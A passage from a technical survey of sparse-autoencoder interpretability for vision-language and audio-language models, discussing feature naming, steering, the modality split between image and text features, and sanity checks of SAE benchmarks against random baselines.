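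Part of that improvement may come from having fewer names to compare. Their method named only 602 visual or multimodal features among the first 5,000, while the earlier method named 1,391, so each name had to score higher than fewer others. On a coarser test, which compared images with categories such as "scene" or "texture", the two methods scored nearly the same (22.0 against 20.8 on CLIP's scale). The added text could also mislead the naming model. If all five questions are about a bus, the model may answer "bus" whatever the feature responds to.

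For CLIP, a third option is to name a direction after the nearest text embedding. SpLiCE and TextSpan do a version of this from the start. They can only return names in their vocabulary, so SpLiCE had trouble with ImageNet's red-breasted mergansers until the researchers added the class names. It also listed "doll" for photographs of people in kimonos, although none showed a doll. CLIP arranges its image and text vectors differently, so the nearest word to an image direction may be the wrong one. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) uses ChatGPT to label the property that a head's TextSpan sentences share, guided by five hand-labelled examples, so any mistake in the sentences passes into the label.

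### Dictionaries inside generative models

In a generative model, researchers can break down the hidden states of the language model and ask what a picture has added to a word. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, did this one word at a time. They collected images for which a captioning model wrote "dog" and took the hidden state at the position that produced this word. These states became the columns of a matrix Z, which they factorised as

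$$Z \approx UV, \qquad V \ge 0$$

The 20 columns of U are the concepts, and V holds their strengths for each image. A penalty keeps most of these strengths small. This dictionary has far fewer directions than the states have dimensions, because it only has to describe how one word's states differ.

Parekh and colleagues name each concept using both images and words. They list the images in which the concept is strongest, and they multiply the concept by the matrix that the language model uses to turn hidden states into words. Among the concepts for "dog", one covered hot dogs, and others covered black dogs, brown dogs, long hair, puppies and dogs at play.

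The concept names were checked on new images by computing a CLIP-based similarity between each image and the words of its strongest concept. For "dog" the average was 0.61, compared with 0.52 for random words and 0.78 for human captions. A simpler dictionary, made of the hidden states with the greatest vector length, scored 0.55 for "dog" but 0.67 for "bus", where the learned concepts scored 0.63. These states come from the last layer before the model chooses a word, so decoding almost any of them gives words related to the one it is about to write. The learned concepts' clearer advantage is that their words overlap less. On average, two of the "dog" concepts shared 9% of their words, whereas two concepts from K-means, which groups the states into clusters, shared 50%. In the early layers, the concepts' words matched their images no better than random words did. The match improved noticeably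 between layers 20 and 25 of 32.

SAEs can also go inside the language model. Zhang and colleagues placed theirs at layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT and let 256 features per token stay active. To find which features led to an answer, they set one feature on one token to zero and measured how far the chosen word's score fell relative to an alternative's. Doing this for every feature would take too many runs, so they approximated the change with a gradient. This combines attribution with decomposition by attributing the answer to features instead of pixels.

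Retraining an SAE for every model takes a lot of compute, and *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether one trained only on text can describe visual tokens. In Gemma, the visual tokens came to fit the text features in the later layers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct they did not, so anyone applying a text SAE to images should first check its reconstruction error on them.

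### Steering with a feature

Pach and colleagues tested their features by changing them. They trained an SAE on the patch vectors of CLIP's image encoder, with 64 times as many features as the vectors have dimensions, and inserted it between the encoder and the rest of LLaVA-1.5-7B. For each patch, they computed the features, set one of them to a chosen value α, and passed on the vector rebuilt from the changed features. They did not change the language model.

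The model was given a white image and asked for a short love poem. As a feature that responds to pencils was raised, the poem took on attributes of pencils until it was only about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. With a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, lowering the knife feature made the model first mistake the knives for wooden utensils and then leave them out, while still describing the strawberries.

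For a broader test, they asked for a one-word description of the white image while setting each of 1,000 features in turn to 100. The average CLIP similarity between the word and the images that most activated the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Correct pairs of image and class name average 0.283, so steering closed about two-thirds of the gap. Steering worked about equally well when the input was an ordinary photograph.

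As with the depth direction that Zou and Marttinen strengthened, this shows that the language model responds to the feature. It is harder to say whether the feature accounts for the model's answer to an ordinary photograph of a pencil, because the test sets the feature to extreme values. In a similar test, Lanza and colleagues set their features to 60, nearly 20 times the average strength. Replacing a patch vector with its reconstruction also discards everything the SAE failed to capture, whichever feature the researcher changes.

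A model can be steered without an SAE. Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering*, extracted concepts from LLaVA with K-means and moved hidden states from one concept towards another by adding the difference between the two concepts' vectors. LLaVA wrote 794 captions with gendered words such as "man". Shifting each concept to its nearest neutral counterpart made 632 of these captions neutral, while adding one average vector to every state changed only 232.

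Khayatan and colleagues also added a vector that pointed from "yes" answers to "no" answers. This turned 828 answers on a set of visual questions into "no" and cut accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 90.8% to 69.0%, while accuracy on other questions fell by about two points. So the direction can be used to control the answer whatever the picture shows, but it doesn't explain how the model reached its original "yes". They also caution that their method depends on concepts lying along straight directions, and that earlier work on language models found features that don't.

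## Do images and text share the same sparse features?

An SAE trained on CLIP's image and text embeddings usually finds mostly separate features for images and for text, even though CLIP's training gives matching images and texts similar embeddings. Researchers call this result the modality split. Shared features would be more useful. For example, a feature active both for photographs of dogs and for sentences about them would show what a picture and its caption have in common, and we could name it from the sentences.

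### Which features come back in a second run

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measured the split in CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, which is trained to predict an image and its text piece by piece. They trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of COCO photographs and captions. These SAEs keep the strongest activations across a whole batch of inputs instead of exactly K per input, so a crowded photograph can use more features than a plain one.

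An SAE starts from random weights, so a feature could be an accident of one training run. To check, the researchers trained five SAEs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, each with 4,096 features and a different random seed. They paired the features of two runs one to one, choosing the pairing P with the highest total similarity, and averaged the cosines:

$$\text{stability} = \max_P \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{k} d_k \cdot d'_{P(k)}$$

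Here d_k is a direction from one dictionary and d′_{P(k)} is its partner in the other. Two identical dictionaries would score 1 even if their features were in a different order. The average over the five runs was 0.16.

Stability averaged only 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but most of them hardly ever contribute to a reconstruction. Papadimitriou and colleagues ranked the features by energy, which is a feature's average strength over the dataset, and the top 512 held about 99% of the total. When they compared only the 512 strongest features of each run, stability rose to 0.92. At that rate the strong features alone would contribute 0.115 to the overall average (0.92 × 512/4,096), so the weak ones hardly match at all.

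Weak features can still be meaningful. Some respond to yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, which are so rare that missing them barely raises the reconstruction error, and one run finds them while another doesn't. Strong features respond to common things such as "red" or "two women". Across seven training mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image, the numbers of image and text features rose and fell with their share of the data, but mostly the same strong features appeared every time.

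Papadimitriou and colleagues weight features by energy when they describe a dictionary, because otherwise 3,584 unstable features would outweigh 512 stable ones. But this weighting favors a feature that is moderately active for every input over one that is very active for one photograph in a thousand.

### Features for one modality

To measure the split, they gave each feature a modality score, the share of its energy that comes from images:

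$$\text{modality score}_k = \frac{\bar a_k^{\,\text{img}}}{\bar a_k^{\,\text{img}} + \bar a_k^{\,\text{txt}}}$$

A feature's score is its average strength on images divided by the sum of its average strengths on images and on text. A feature that averages 0.19 on images and 0.01 on text scores 0.95. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with some features near 0.5. Weighting the features by energy left almost nothing near 0.5.

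The researchers tested whether these features only distinguish images from texts. They projected all the embeddings onto each feature's direction and measured how accurately the resulting number separated the two. An accuracy of 1 means that the direction encodes modality, and 0.5 means that it is at right angles to any direction that does. Many features scored near 0.5, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, although the strongest features were often close to 1.

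A feature can therefore be active only for images even though its direction is almost the same for both modalities. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.28, and the encoder's reading for the dog feature is 0.30 for dog photographs and 0.26 for captions about dogs. The photographs get a strength of 0.30 and the captions get zero, so the modality score is 1. Here the split comes from the SAE, not from CLIP. The researchers illustrate this effect but don't measure how many features it accounts for.

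They also looked for pairs of features that connect the modalities. The bridge score of image feature i and text feature j is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[a_i^{\,\text{img}}\, a_j^{\,\text{txt}}\big]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where the average runs over matching image-text pairs. It is high when the two features are active together and their directions are similar. If we write both embeddings as weighted sums of features, and ignore the constant b and the reconstruction error, the dot product of an image and its caption is the sum of a_i a_j (d_i · d_j) over all feature pairs. The entries of B therefore add up to the average match score of true pairs, and each entry is one feature pair's share of it.

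In CLIP, the text feature for "banana" is linked to several image features, such as bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up. An image feature for surfboards is linked to a cluster of text features. So a photograph and its caption can match without sharing any features. However, the bridge score doesn't compare true pairs with mismatched ones, so two features that are active for almost every input can score high without linking any particular concept.

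### A loss that rewards sharing

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute the split between image and text features largely to how researchers train SAEs. The usual loss rewards accurate reconstruction but does not reward representing a photograph and its caption with the same feature.

They prove that a shared alternative always exists. Take a photograph and a caption whose embeddings have a positive dot product but no features in common. At least one image direction d₁ and one text direction d₂ must then have a positive cosine, because otherwise no term in the sum above could be positive. If that cosine is 0.5, we can rewrite the text direction as

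$$d_2 = 0.5\, d_1 + 0.87\, d_3$$

where d₃ is a new direction at right angles to d₁. With d₃ in the dictionary, the caption can use d₁, which the photograph already uses, at the price of one extra active feature.

The theorem is weaker than it seems. It allows adding a new direction for every image-text pair in the dataset, and it doesn't guarantee that d₃ represents anything. It also doesn't establish how much of the caption the shared feature describes.

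The practical part of the paper is a new loss. For a photograph with strengths z and its caption with strengths w, Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse penalty to the reconstruction error:

$$\lambda \sum_k \sqrt{z_k^2 + w_k^2}$$

Suppose the photograph and the caption each need one feature at strength 1. If they use different features, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If they use the same one, it is √2, about 1.41, so sharing lowers the penalty. Training also hides a random fifth of the features, the same ones for the photograph and its caption, so both must use features from the same remaining set.

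They trained SAEs on CLIP embeddings of CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images, with 8,192 features and 32 active per input. To test the features, they did zero-shot classification with the lists of strengths instead of the embeddings, picking the class name whose list was most similar to the image's. If the dictionary were completely split, every similarity would be zero. These are the accuracies in percent:

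| Vectors compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 65.7 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
| With group-sparse loss | 80.8 | 52.6 | 35.4 |
| With group-sparse loss and masking | 84.2 | 55.4 | 37.3 |
| CLIP's own embeddings | 91.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes. The standard SAE scored 65.7%, so its split is far from complete. The new loss closes most of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 but little of it on ImageNet. With SigLIP 2, the standard SAE scored 91.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the full method's 90.6%. On ImageNet, the full method gained 3 points with SigLIP 2 and 8 with AIMv2.

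The new loss also increased the number of shared features. With SigLIP 2, 3,206 features were active for both modalities with the standard SAE, and 6,972 with the full method. However, a feature counts as shared here if it is active for at least one image and one text among 10,000 pairs. A feature that is active for 500 photographs and one caption would count, although its modality score would be close to 1.

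Kaushik and colleagues ran the same comparison on CLAP, using music clips and their descriptions. They believe this is the first use of SAEs on a shared space for sound and text. Accuracy at naming a clip's genre was 37.6% for the standard SAE, 70.5% with the group-sparse loss, 67.2% for the full method, which adds masking, and 71.0% for CLAP's own embeddings. The full method was slightly better than CLAP at naming instruments, 35.4% against 33.9%. In one demonstration, they searched a music collection for "A peaceful song" while raising a feature named "violin". A small increase brought up a recording with a violin in the background, and a larger one brought up a recording with the violin as the main instrument.

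### What makes a face "blonde"?

They also used the features to explain a probe. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and they trained a linear probe on CLIP embeddings of these to detect blonde hair. If θ is the vector of the probe's weights, the probe's score for a photograph is approximately

$$\theta \cdot x \approx \sum_k a_k\, (d_k \cdot \theta)$$

so features with a large d_k · θ push the answer towards "blonde". They named every feature after the word or phrase with the nearest CLIP text embedding and listed the seven features with the largest values.

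The lists for the standard and group-sparse SAEs both included "golden retriever". The standard SAE's list also included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron", while the group-sparse SAE's included "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "britney spears". These last three terms suggest that the probe relies partly on gender, which earlier work had found to be correlated with blonde hair in CelebA.

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that naming features this way works only if the dictionary is shared. That is plausible, because the method compares an image direction with word vectors. But the ranking uses only d_k · θ and leaves out a_k, the feature's strength in the photograph. A heron feature with the right name and a pale yellow bird in its top images could rank high even if it is never active for a face. Ranking by the average of a_k (d_k · θ) over the CelebA photographs would remove such features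 and show how much of the improvement comes from better names.

### The same concept in two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) that the split between image and text features comes from the embeddings. If "baseball" has one direction in images and another in text, an SAE needs two features to reconstruct both accurately.

To test this, they trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, using COCO and four models (CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2). For each combination of an image feature and a text feature, they measured how strongly the two activations correlate across matching image-text pairs, then compared the features' directions. Features that were active together tended to have more similar directions, but the directions usually differed even when the correlation was 0.8 or higher. For example, an image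 feature and a text feature that both respond to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine of 0.58 (an angle of about 55 degrees). A pair for policemen had a cosine of 0.50.

Some of this difference must come from the SAEs, which estimate directions imperfectly. The seed test gives a rough idea of how much. Strong features from two runs on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings had an average cosine of 0.92, much closer to 1 than 0.58 is. For weak features, though, estimation error could explain the whole difference. Correlated features may also represent different concepts. For example, an image feature for baseball fields would correlate with a text feature for the word "baseball".

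Lee and colleagues work out what it costs to force two such directions into one feature. Suppose the image direction φ and the text direction ψ both have length 1 and their cosine is ρ. The best single direction for both is the one halfway between them. The squared cosine between this middle direction and either original is (1 + ρ)/2, so each loses

$$1 - \frac{1+\rho}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of its squared length. At ρ = 0.5 the two directions are 60 degrees apart, the middle one is 30 degrees from each, and the loss is 25%. For the baseball pair it would be 21%. An SAE with enough features avoids this loss by using two, so a loss based only on reconstruction favours the split.

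The same calculation shows the effect of the group-sparse penalty. With ρ = 0.5 and a concept that always has strength 1, two separate features give a penalty of 2λ and no reconstruction error. One shared feature gives a penalty of 1.22λ and a reconstruction error of 0.5 (0.25 for each modality). Using no feature gives a reconstruction error of 2. The SAE therefore keeps two features while λ is below about 0.65, merges them between 0.65 and 1.22, and stops representing the concept above 1.22, so no value of λ gives both a shared feature and an exact reconstruction.

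### Two dictionaries, matched afterwards

Lee and colleagues therefore keep the two SAEs separate and match their features after training. They choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation over matching pairs, then renumber the text features to fit, which leaves every direction unchanged. They compared this method with SAEs trained on both modalities, using CLIP embeddings of CC3M and giving every method the same total number of weights. The rival methods included the group-sparse loss without the masking, and the Iso-Energy loss from *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, which rewards similar lists of strengths for an image and its caption.

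| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Right caption ranked first (%) | Right image ranked first (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| One SAE, Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| One SAE, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Two SAEs, not matched | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Two SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

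The matched SAEs found the right caption more than twice as often as any other method and had the lowest reconstruction error. On ImageNet, the group-sparse loss performed slightly better.

The ImageNet result also held with larger models. The group-sparse loss scored 45.0% against the matched SAEs' 35.9% with a larger CLIP model, and 53.9% against 42.4% with a large OpenCLIP model. The ordinary shared SAE also did better than the matched SAEs in both cases. The matched SAEs' lead in finding captions shrank with the large OpenCLIP model, to 27.4% against the ordinary shared SAE's 26.5%. A likely reason for the matched SAEs' weaker results is that the matching allows each image feature only one text feature, whereas the bridge scores linked one text feature for bananas to several image features. ImageNet's class names may also activate different text features from the web captions that determined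 the matching.

### Testing the two explanations against each other

If the usual loss were the only cause of unshared features, a loss that rewards sharing should produce shared features without worsening reconstruction. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, the group-sparse loss raised the reconstruction error by about 17%. The results in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* seem to conflict with this. On six models, the Iso-Energy loss barely changed the share of variance that the SAE reconstructed (from 85.9% to 83.7% on a small CLIP model, and from 88.4% to 88.5% on SigLIP 2). But the researchers had chosen the largest loss weight that lowered this share by less than 5 points, so the change was small partly because of their choice.

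If different directions were the whole cause, an ordinary SAE should share features wherever the directions coincide. Both papers tested this on artificial embeddings with known directions, and their results conflict. Lee and colleagues found that when image and text directions were identical, an ordinary shared SAE did better than two separate ones. In the other paper, an ordinary SAE matched the true pattern of active features with an accuracy of only 0.29 when the directions were identical, and the Iso-Energy loss raised this to 0.52. When the directions differed, the SAE scored about 0.82 with or without that loss. The two papers used different kinds of SAE and built their artificial data differently, so it isn't clear which result carries over to CLIP.

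Evidence from probes also supports the claim about directions. Koishigarina and colleagues trained image and text probes on CLIP's links between colours and shapes, and the image probes pointed in very different directions from the text probes. Their probes did not use an SAE, so an SAE training loss could not have caused the difference.

Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. The image and text directions differ for at least some concepts, so sharing a feature between them increases the loss, and the usual loss doesn't encourage an SAE to share even where the increase would be small. The two explanations are also mathematically compatible. The text direction for "baseball" can be written as 0.58 times the image direction plus a remainder that only text uses. Kaushik and colleagues would make the common part a feature, while Lee and colleagues would keep the two whole directions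 and record that they belong together.

Lee and colleagues also prove that if there is a modality gap, at least one concept must have different directions in images and text. The proof adds little, because it assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. Captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so a gap could arise even if every shared concept had the same direction in both.

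### How many features are shared?

Researchers also disagree about how common shared features are. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, most features learned with the Iso-Energy loss were active for both modalities at moderate strength, and a handful of very strong ones were active for only one modality. Those few behaved like constants added to every image or every text. Removing all the one-modality features nearly closed the modality gap. It lowered retrieval recall by about 0.02 or less on five of the six models and by 0.125 on the small CLIP model.

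Papadimitriou and colleagues found almost all the energy in one-modality features, partly because a few strong features that only mark an input as an image or a text can hold much of the energy, even if many weaker features are shared. The loss also matters, since Iso-Energy training encourages shared features and their SAEs were trained without such a term.

Some features that respond to only one modality have no counterpart in the other. In the Iso-Energy dictionaries, these included features for badly cropped pictures and for patterns of names in text. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, argue that such specialisation is useful rather than a defect. Without using an SAE, they sorted the individual entries of CLIP's embedding by how much larger each is for images than for texts. Entries that were larger for images responded to repeated patterns or to blue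 water, and entries that were larger for text responded to feelings and atmosphere.

Yan and colleagues checked the sorting by deleting entries and training a classifier on the rest. Deleting 426 image entries lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% for 426 random entries. Deleting 554 text entries lowered text classification accuracy from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random ones. Deleting the sorted entries lowered accuracy more than deleting random ones, as expected, but by at most one percentage point, so most of the information useful for these tasks must be spread over both kinds of entry.

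### Generative models and sound

In a generative model, one SAE can learn from visual tokens and words together. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and improved the features by constraining only the image side. An ordinary SAE treats each patch separately, so a feature for a park bench may also be active on patches of grass. Their method groups patches into regions by the model's attention between them and their distance in the picture. One penalty discourages a feature from being active in several regions, and another encourages the patches in a region to use the same few features.

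At layer 15, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and the best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the SAE still reconstructed over 99% of the variance. The researchers computed the test regions in the same way as the training regions, so the rise shows that the penalties work but not that the features match real objects better. The effect on text is more interesting because the penalties don't apply to text. A language model summarised what activated each feature in images and in text, then judged whether the two summaries agreed. At layer 5, the share of features with consistent summaries rose by 4.3%, a small gain that depends on the language model's judgement.

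Other researchers look for paired directions without an SAE. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, studied a CLAP model with 1,024-dimensional embeddings. They subtracted the average text vector from the texts and the average audio vector from the sounds. They then looked for a text direction and an audio direction along which matching captions and clips vary together as much as possible, then for the next such pair at right angles to the first, and so on. Each pair is ranked by its covariance, which equals

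$$\text{correlation} \times \text{spread in text} \times \text{spread in audio}$$

Canonical correlation analysis, a related method that researchers have applied to CLIP, ranks pairs by correlation alone. Zhu and colleagues object that this discards the strength of the signal. A pair with a correlation of 0.9 and a spread of 0.01 in each modality would rank above one with a correlation of 0.5 and spreads of 0.1, although the second pair has over 50 times the covariance and so contributes far more to the match score. They add that the CLIP version requires a lot of computation.

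For matching captions and clips, the terms that multiply a text direction by its paired audio direction contributed 0.194 to the match score on average, and the top 100 of the 1,024 pairs accounted for nearly all of that. The text and audio directions were well aligned only within this group. The remaining directions, which are specific to each modality, held roughly 17% of the squared length of the centred text vectors and 13% of that of the audio vectors.

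Keeping only the top 100 values in each embedding barely changed retrieval on Clotho, a set of captioned sounds, where the right sound came first for 17.3% of captions, down from 17.4%. On AudioCaps, another set of captioned sounds, the right caption came first for 36.9% of sounds, down from 40.7%. Choosing the main directions separately for each modality reduced the Clotho figure to 0.06%, because a position in one list of directions then had no relation to the same position in the other. Two unmatched SAEs scored zero for the same reason.

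These directions are not sparse features, because every input has some value on each of them. They must also be at right angles to one another, so they can mix concepts. The leading text direction responds to both traffic and birdsong, while others seem to represent speech, machinery or sirens.

### Naming an image feature with words

Naming an image feature after the nearest text embedding is risky because the image and text directions for a concept can differ. If the image direction for baseball is 55 degrees away from the text direction for baseball, the text direction for another word may be closer. Subtracting the average image and text vectors, as SpLiCE does, removes only the part of the difference that all concepts share.

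Group-sparse training gives better names partly because it moves the feature. If a concept's image and text directions have a cosine of 0.5, the shared direction midway between them has a cosine of 0.87 with the text direction, so the right word is easier to find. But the name then describes the shared direction, which captures 75% of the squared length of the image direction. The rest of how CLIP's image vectors represent the concept stays unnamed.

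Image and text features can be matched by how often they are active together, without comparing their directions. Lee and colleagues tested such matches by steering image embeddings. For each of COCO's 80 kinds of object, they found the text feature that best picks out captions mentioning the object and looked up the matched image feature. They then added the image feature's direction to the embeddings of 100 photographs without the object. The images nearest to the changed embeddings contained the object more often than with either of the shared-SAE losses. A text feature can therefore be used to find a useful image feature even when the directions of the two features differ.

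Co-activation can still give a feature the wrong name when things usually appear together, like the birds and branches that misled the naming model of Ferrando and colleagues. Features that respond to a texture or a badly cropped picture may have no matching caption feature, and the only way to name them is to look at the images.

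## Do sparse features belong to the model or to the method?

A sparse feature can look meaningful without reflecting anything the model learned, because the data already have structure. Sorting a photo collection by average colour would put mostly sea in one group and mostly lawns in another, and both groups would be easy to name even though no neural network was involved. So if an SAE finds a "sea" feature in CLIP, that feature may be something CLIP learned from its captions, or something that almost any processing of the pictures would preserve. The SAE's training also shapes the features, because it favours directions that reconstruct many inputs with few active features.

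Researchers test whether sparse features come from the model or the method by replacing one component with random numbers and checking whether the features get worse. Most of these experiments use text-only language models, so applying their results to CLIP or LLaVA is partly a guess.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Real embeddings don't come with a list of true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore made artificial vectors from known ones. They drew 3,200 random directions f_i in a space with 100 dimensions and built each vector as

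$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

where b_i is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features were active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 features and about 20 active per input, so the settings matched the data exactly.

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The other three SAEs found almost none, although they reconstructed about 67% of the variance. One of these was BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs. Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in its dictionary.

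In a more realistic version, some features were active in one vector out of 16 and others in one out of 300,000. All four SAEs reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features, while the other three found 7% to 9%. Almost all the features they found were among the most frequent.

These data are hard to decompose. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the inner product for an absent feature is typically off by about 0.45 (√20 × 0.1), nearly half the strength of an active one. But TopK's success on the equally common features shows that those features could be recovered. The other SAEs learned a different dictionary that still reconstructed the vectors fairly well, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

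### Dictionaries with random parts

On real vectors, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The frozen decoder keeps its dictionary directions at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder. The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move as long as its cosine with the starting direction stays at least 0.8. The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, so training can set a feature's threshold and decoder direction but not what the feature responds to.

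They trained all of them on vectors from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model, with 73,728 features and about 160 active at a time. One test was sparse probing, which picks the single feature, or the five features, that best identify a property of a text, such as its topic or language, and fits a classifier to them. Guessing scores 0.5. Another was causal editing. The researchers copy feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and check that the model now places Paris in Japan while still having its people speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK:

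| Version | Variance reconstructed | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines nearly match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the table shows that the baseline scores for probing and editing come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did well at probing and badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. So training the whole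 SAE helps, but by less than one would expect if the scores measured whether an SAE had discovered real features.

The baselines also keep a lot of learned structure. The language model is fully trained in every version, so its vectors reflect what it learned. The frozen decoder in the table had directions drawn to match the spread of Gemma's real vectors. When the directions were drawn evenly from the whole space instead, it reconstructed only 43% of the variance.

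The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini describes the texts that activate a feature, and a separate copy uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. An SAE with a frozen decoder can learn to detect legal language as well as any other SAE, so its high score isn't surprising. Freezing the encoder is the harder test, and only about 30% of that SAE's features scored above 0.7.

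The soft-frozen decoder isn't very random either. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any target at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within the allowed range is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a decoder direction can partly align with a true direction outside that range. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of about 0.31, editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing from 0.659 to 0.637. The result therefore mostly holds up against this objection.

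An edit with no effect should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. One frozen baseline on Llama-3-8B reconstructed none of the variance and performed exactly at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. The trained SAEs on Gemma's layer 19 scored about 0.51, so the test can barely distinguish good features from useless ones there or on Llama.

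### A model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs normally on randomised language models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one variant the word embeddings kept their trained values, and in another they were random too.

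Each of 100 features per SAE was scored by giving a language model the feature's description and having it judge which marked words in a text activated the feature. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, but the gap was wider on small models. Scores fell to about chance in a control where the trained model received a fresh random vector at every occurrence of a word, so that "dog" never had the same vector twice.

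The control suggests where the interpretable features come from. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives

$$W x = (W D)\, z$$

The strengths z stay the same and only the directions change. A random network therefore preserves much of the sparse structure of its input, including which word each vector represents. This is also why a probe could tag parts of speech so well from an untrained network.

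Heap and colleagues did find that trained and randomised models differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, but in randomised models it was usually lower and did not grow, so their features mostly responded to one word or a handful. The data alone can therefore produce a feature for the word "dog", but probably not one for sentences about loyalty.

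They tested no image models. By the same reasoning, an image encoder with random weights should give similar vectors to patches with similar pixels, and an SAE might find features there for blue sky or short grass. It would be much harder to get a single feature from that encoder for dogs in both photographs and cartoons. This makes abstract features better evidence of learning than well-defined ones. The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues doesn't measure abstractness, and it tends to favour features whose images look alike.

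### Scores that fall as the SAE improves

If random baselines do well on a benchmark, the benchmark may be at fault. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models, partly by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For probing with one feature, the scores of two single runs must differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table above is 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which lowers the threshold, but the scores of their trained SAEs varied by about 0.026 and the gap was not statistically significant. A near-tie on this test may therefore mean only that the test is too coarse to detect a difference.

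Two of the SAEBench tests failed more seriously. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a deliberately biased classifier, for instance on texts in which all the doctors are men, then delete the features linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether deleting the features for one class damages only the classifier for that class. When Chanin deleted the top 500 features, both scores fell as the SAE trained, as if an untrained SAE were better.

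Chanin also used synthetic data with 16,384 known features to compare each score with the SAE's true quality. Across 35 SAEs, the rank correlation with true quality was between 0.49 and 0.76 for probing individual features, and −0.03 for targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting, ranked a perfect SAE built from the true directions below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

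Synthetic data can't validate interpretability scores or causal editing, two of the measures on which the frozen baselines looked best, because both need real language. The most reliable test was a newer form of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, with a threshold of 0.004 for single runs. Running the frozen baselines on it would show whether the small gap on probing is real.

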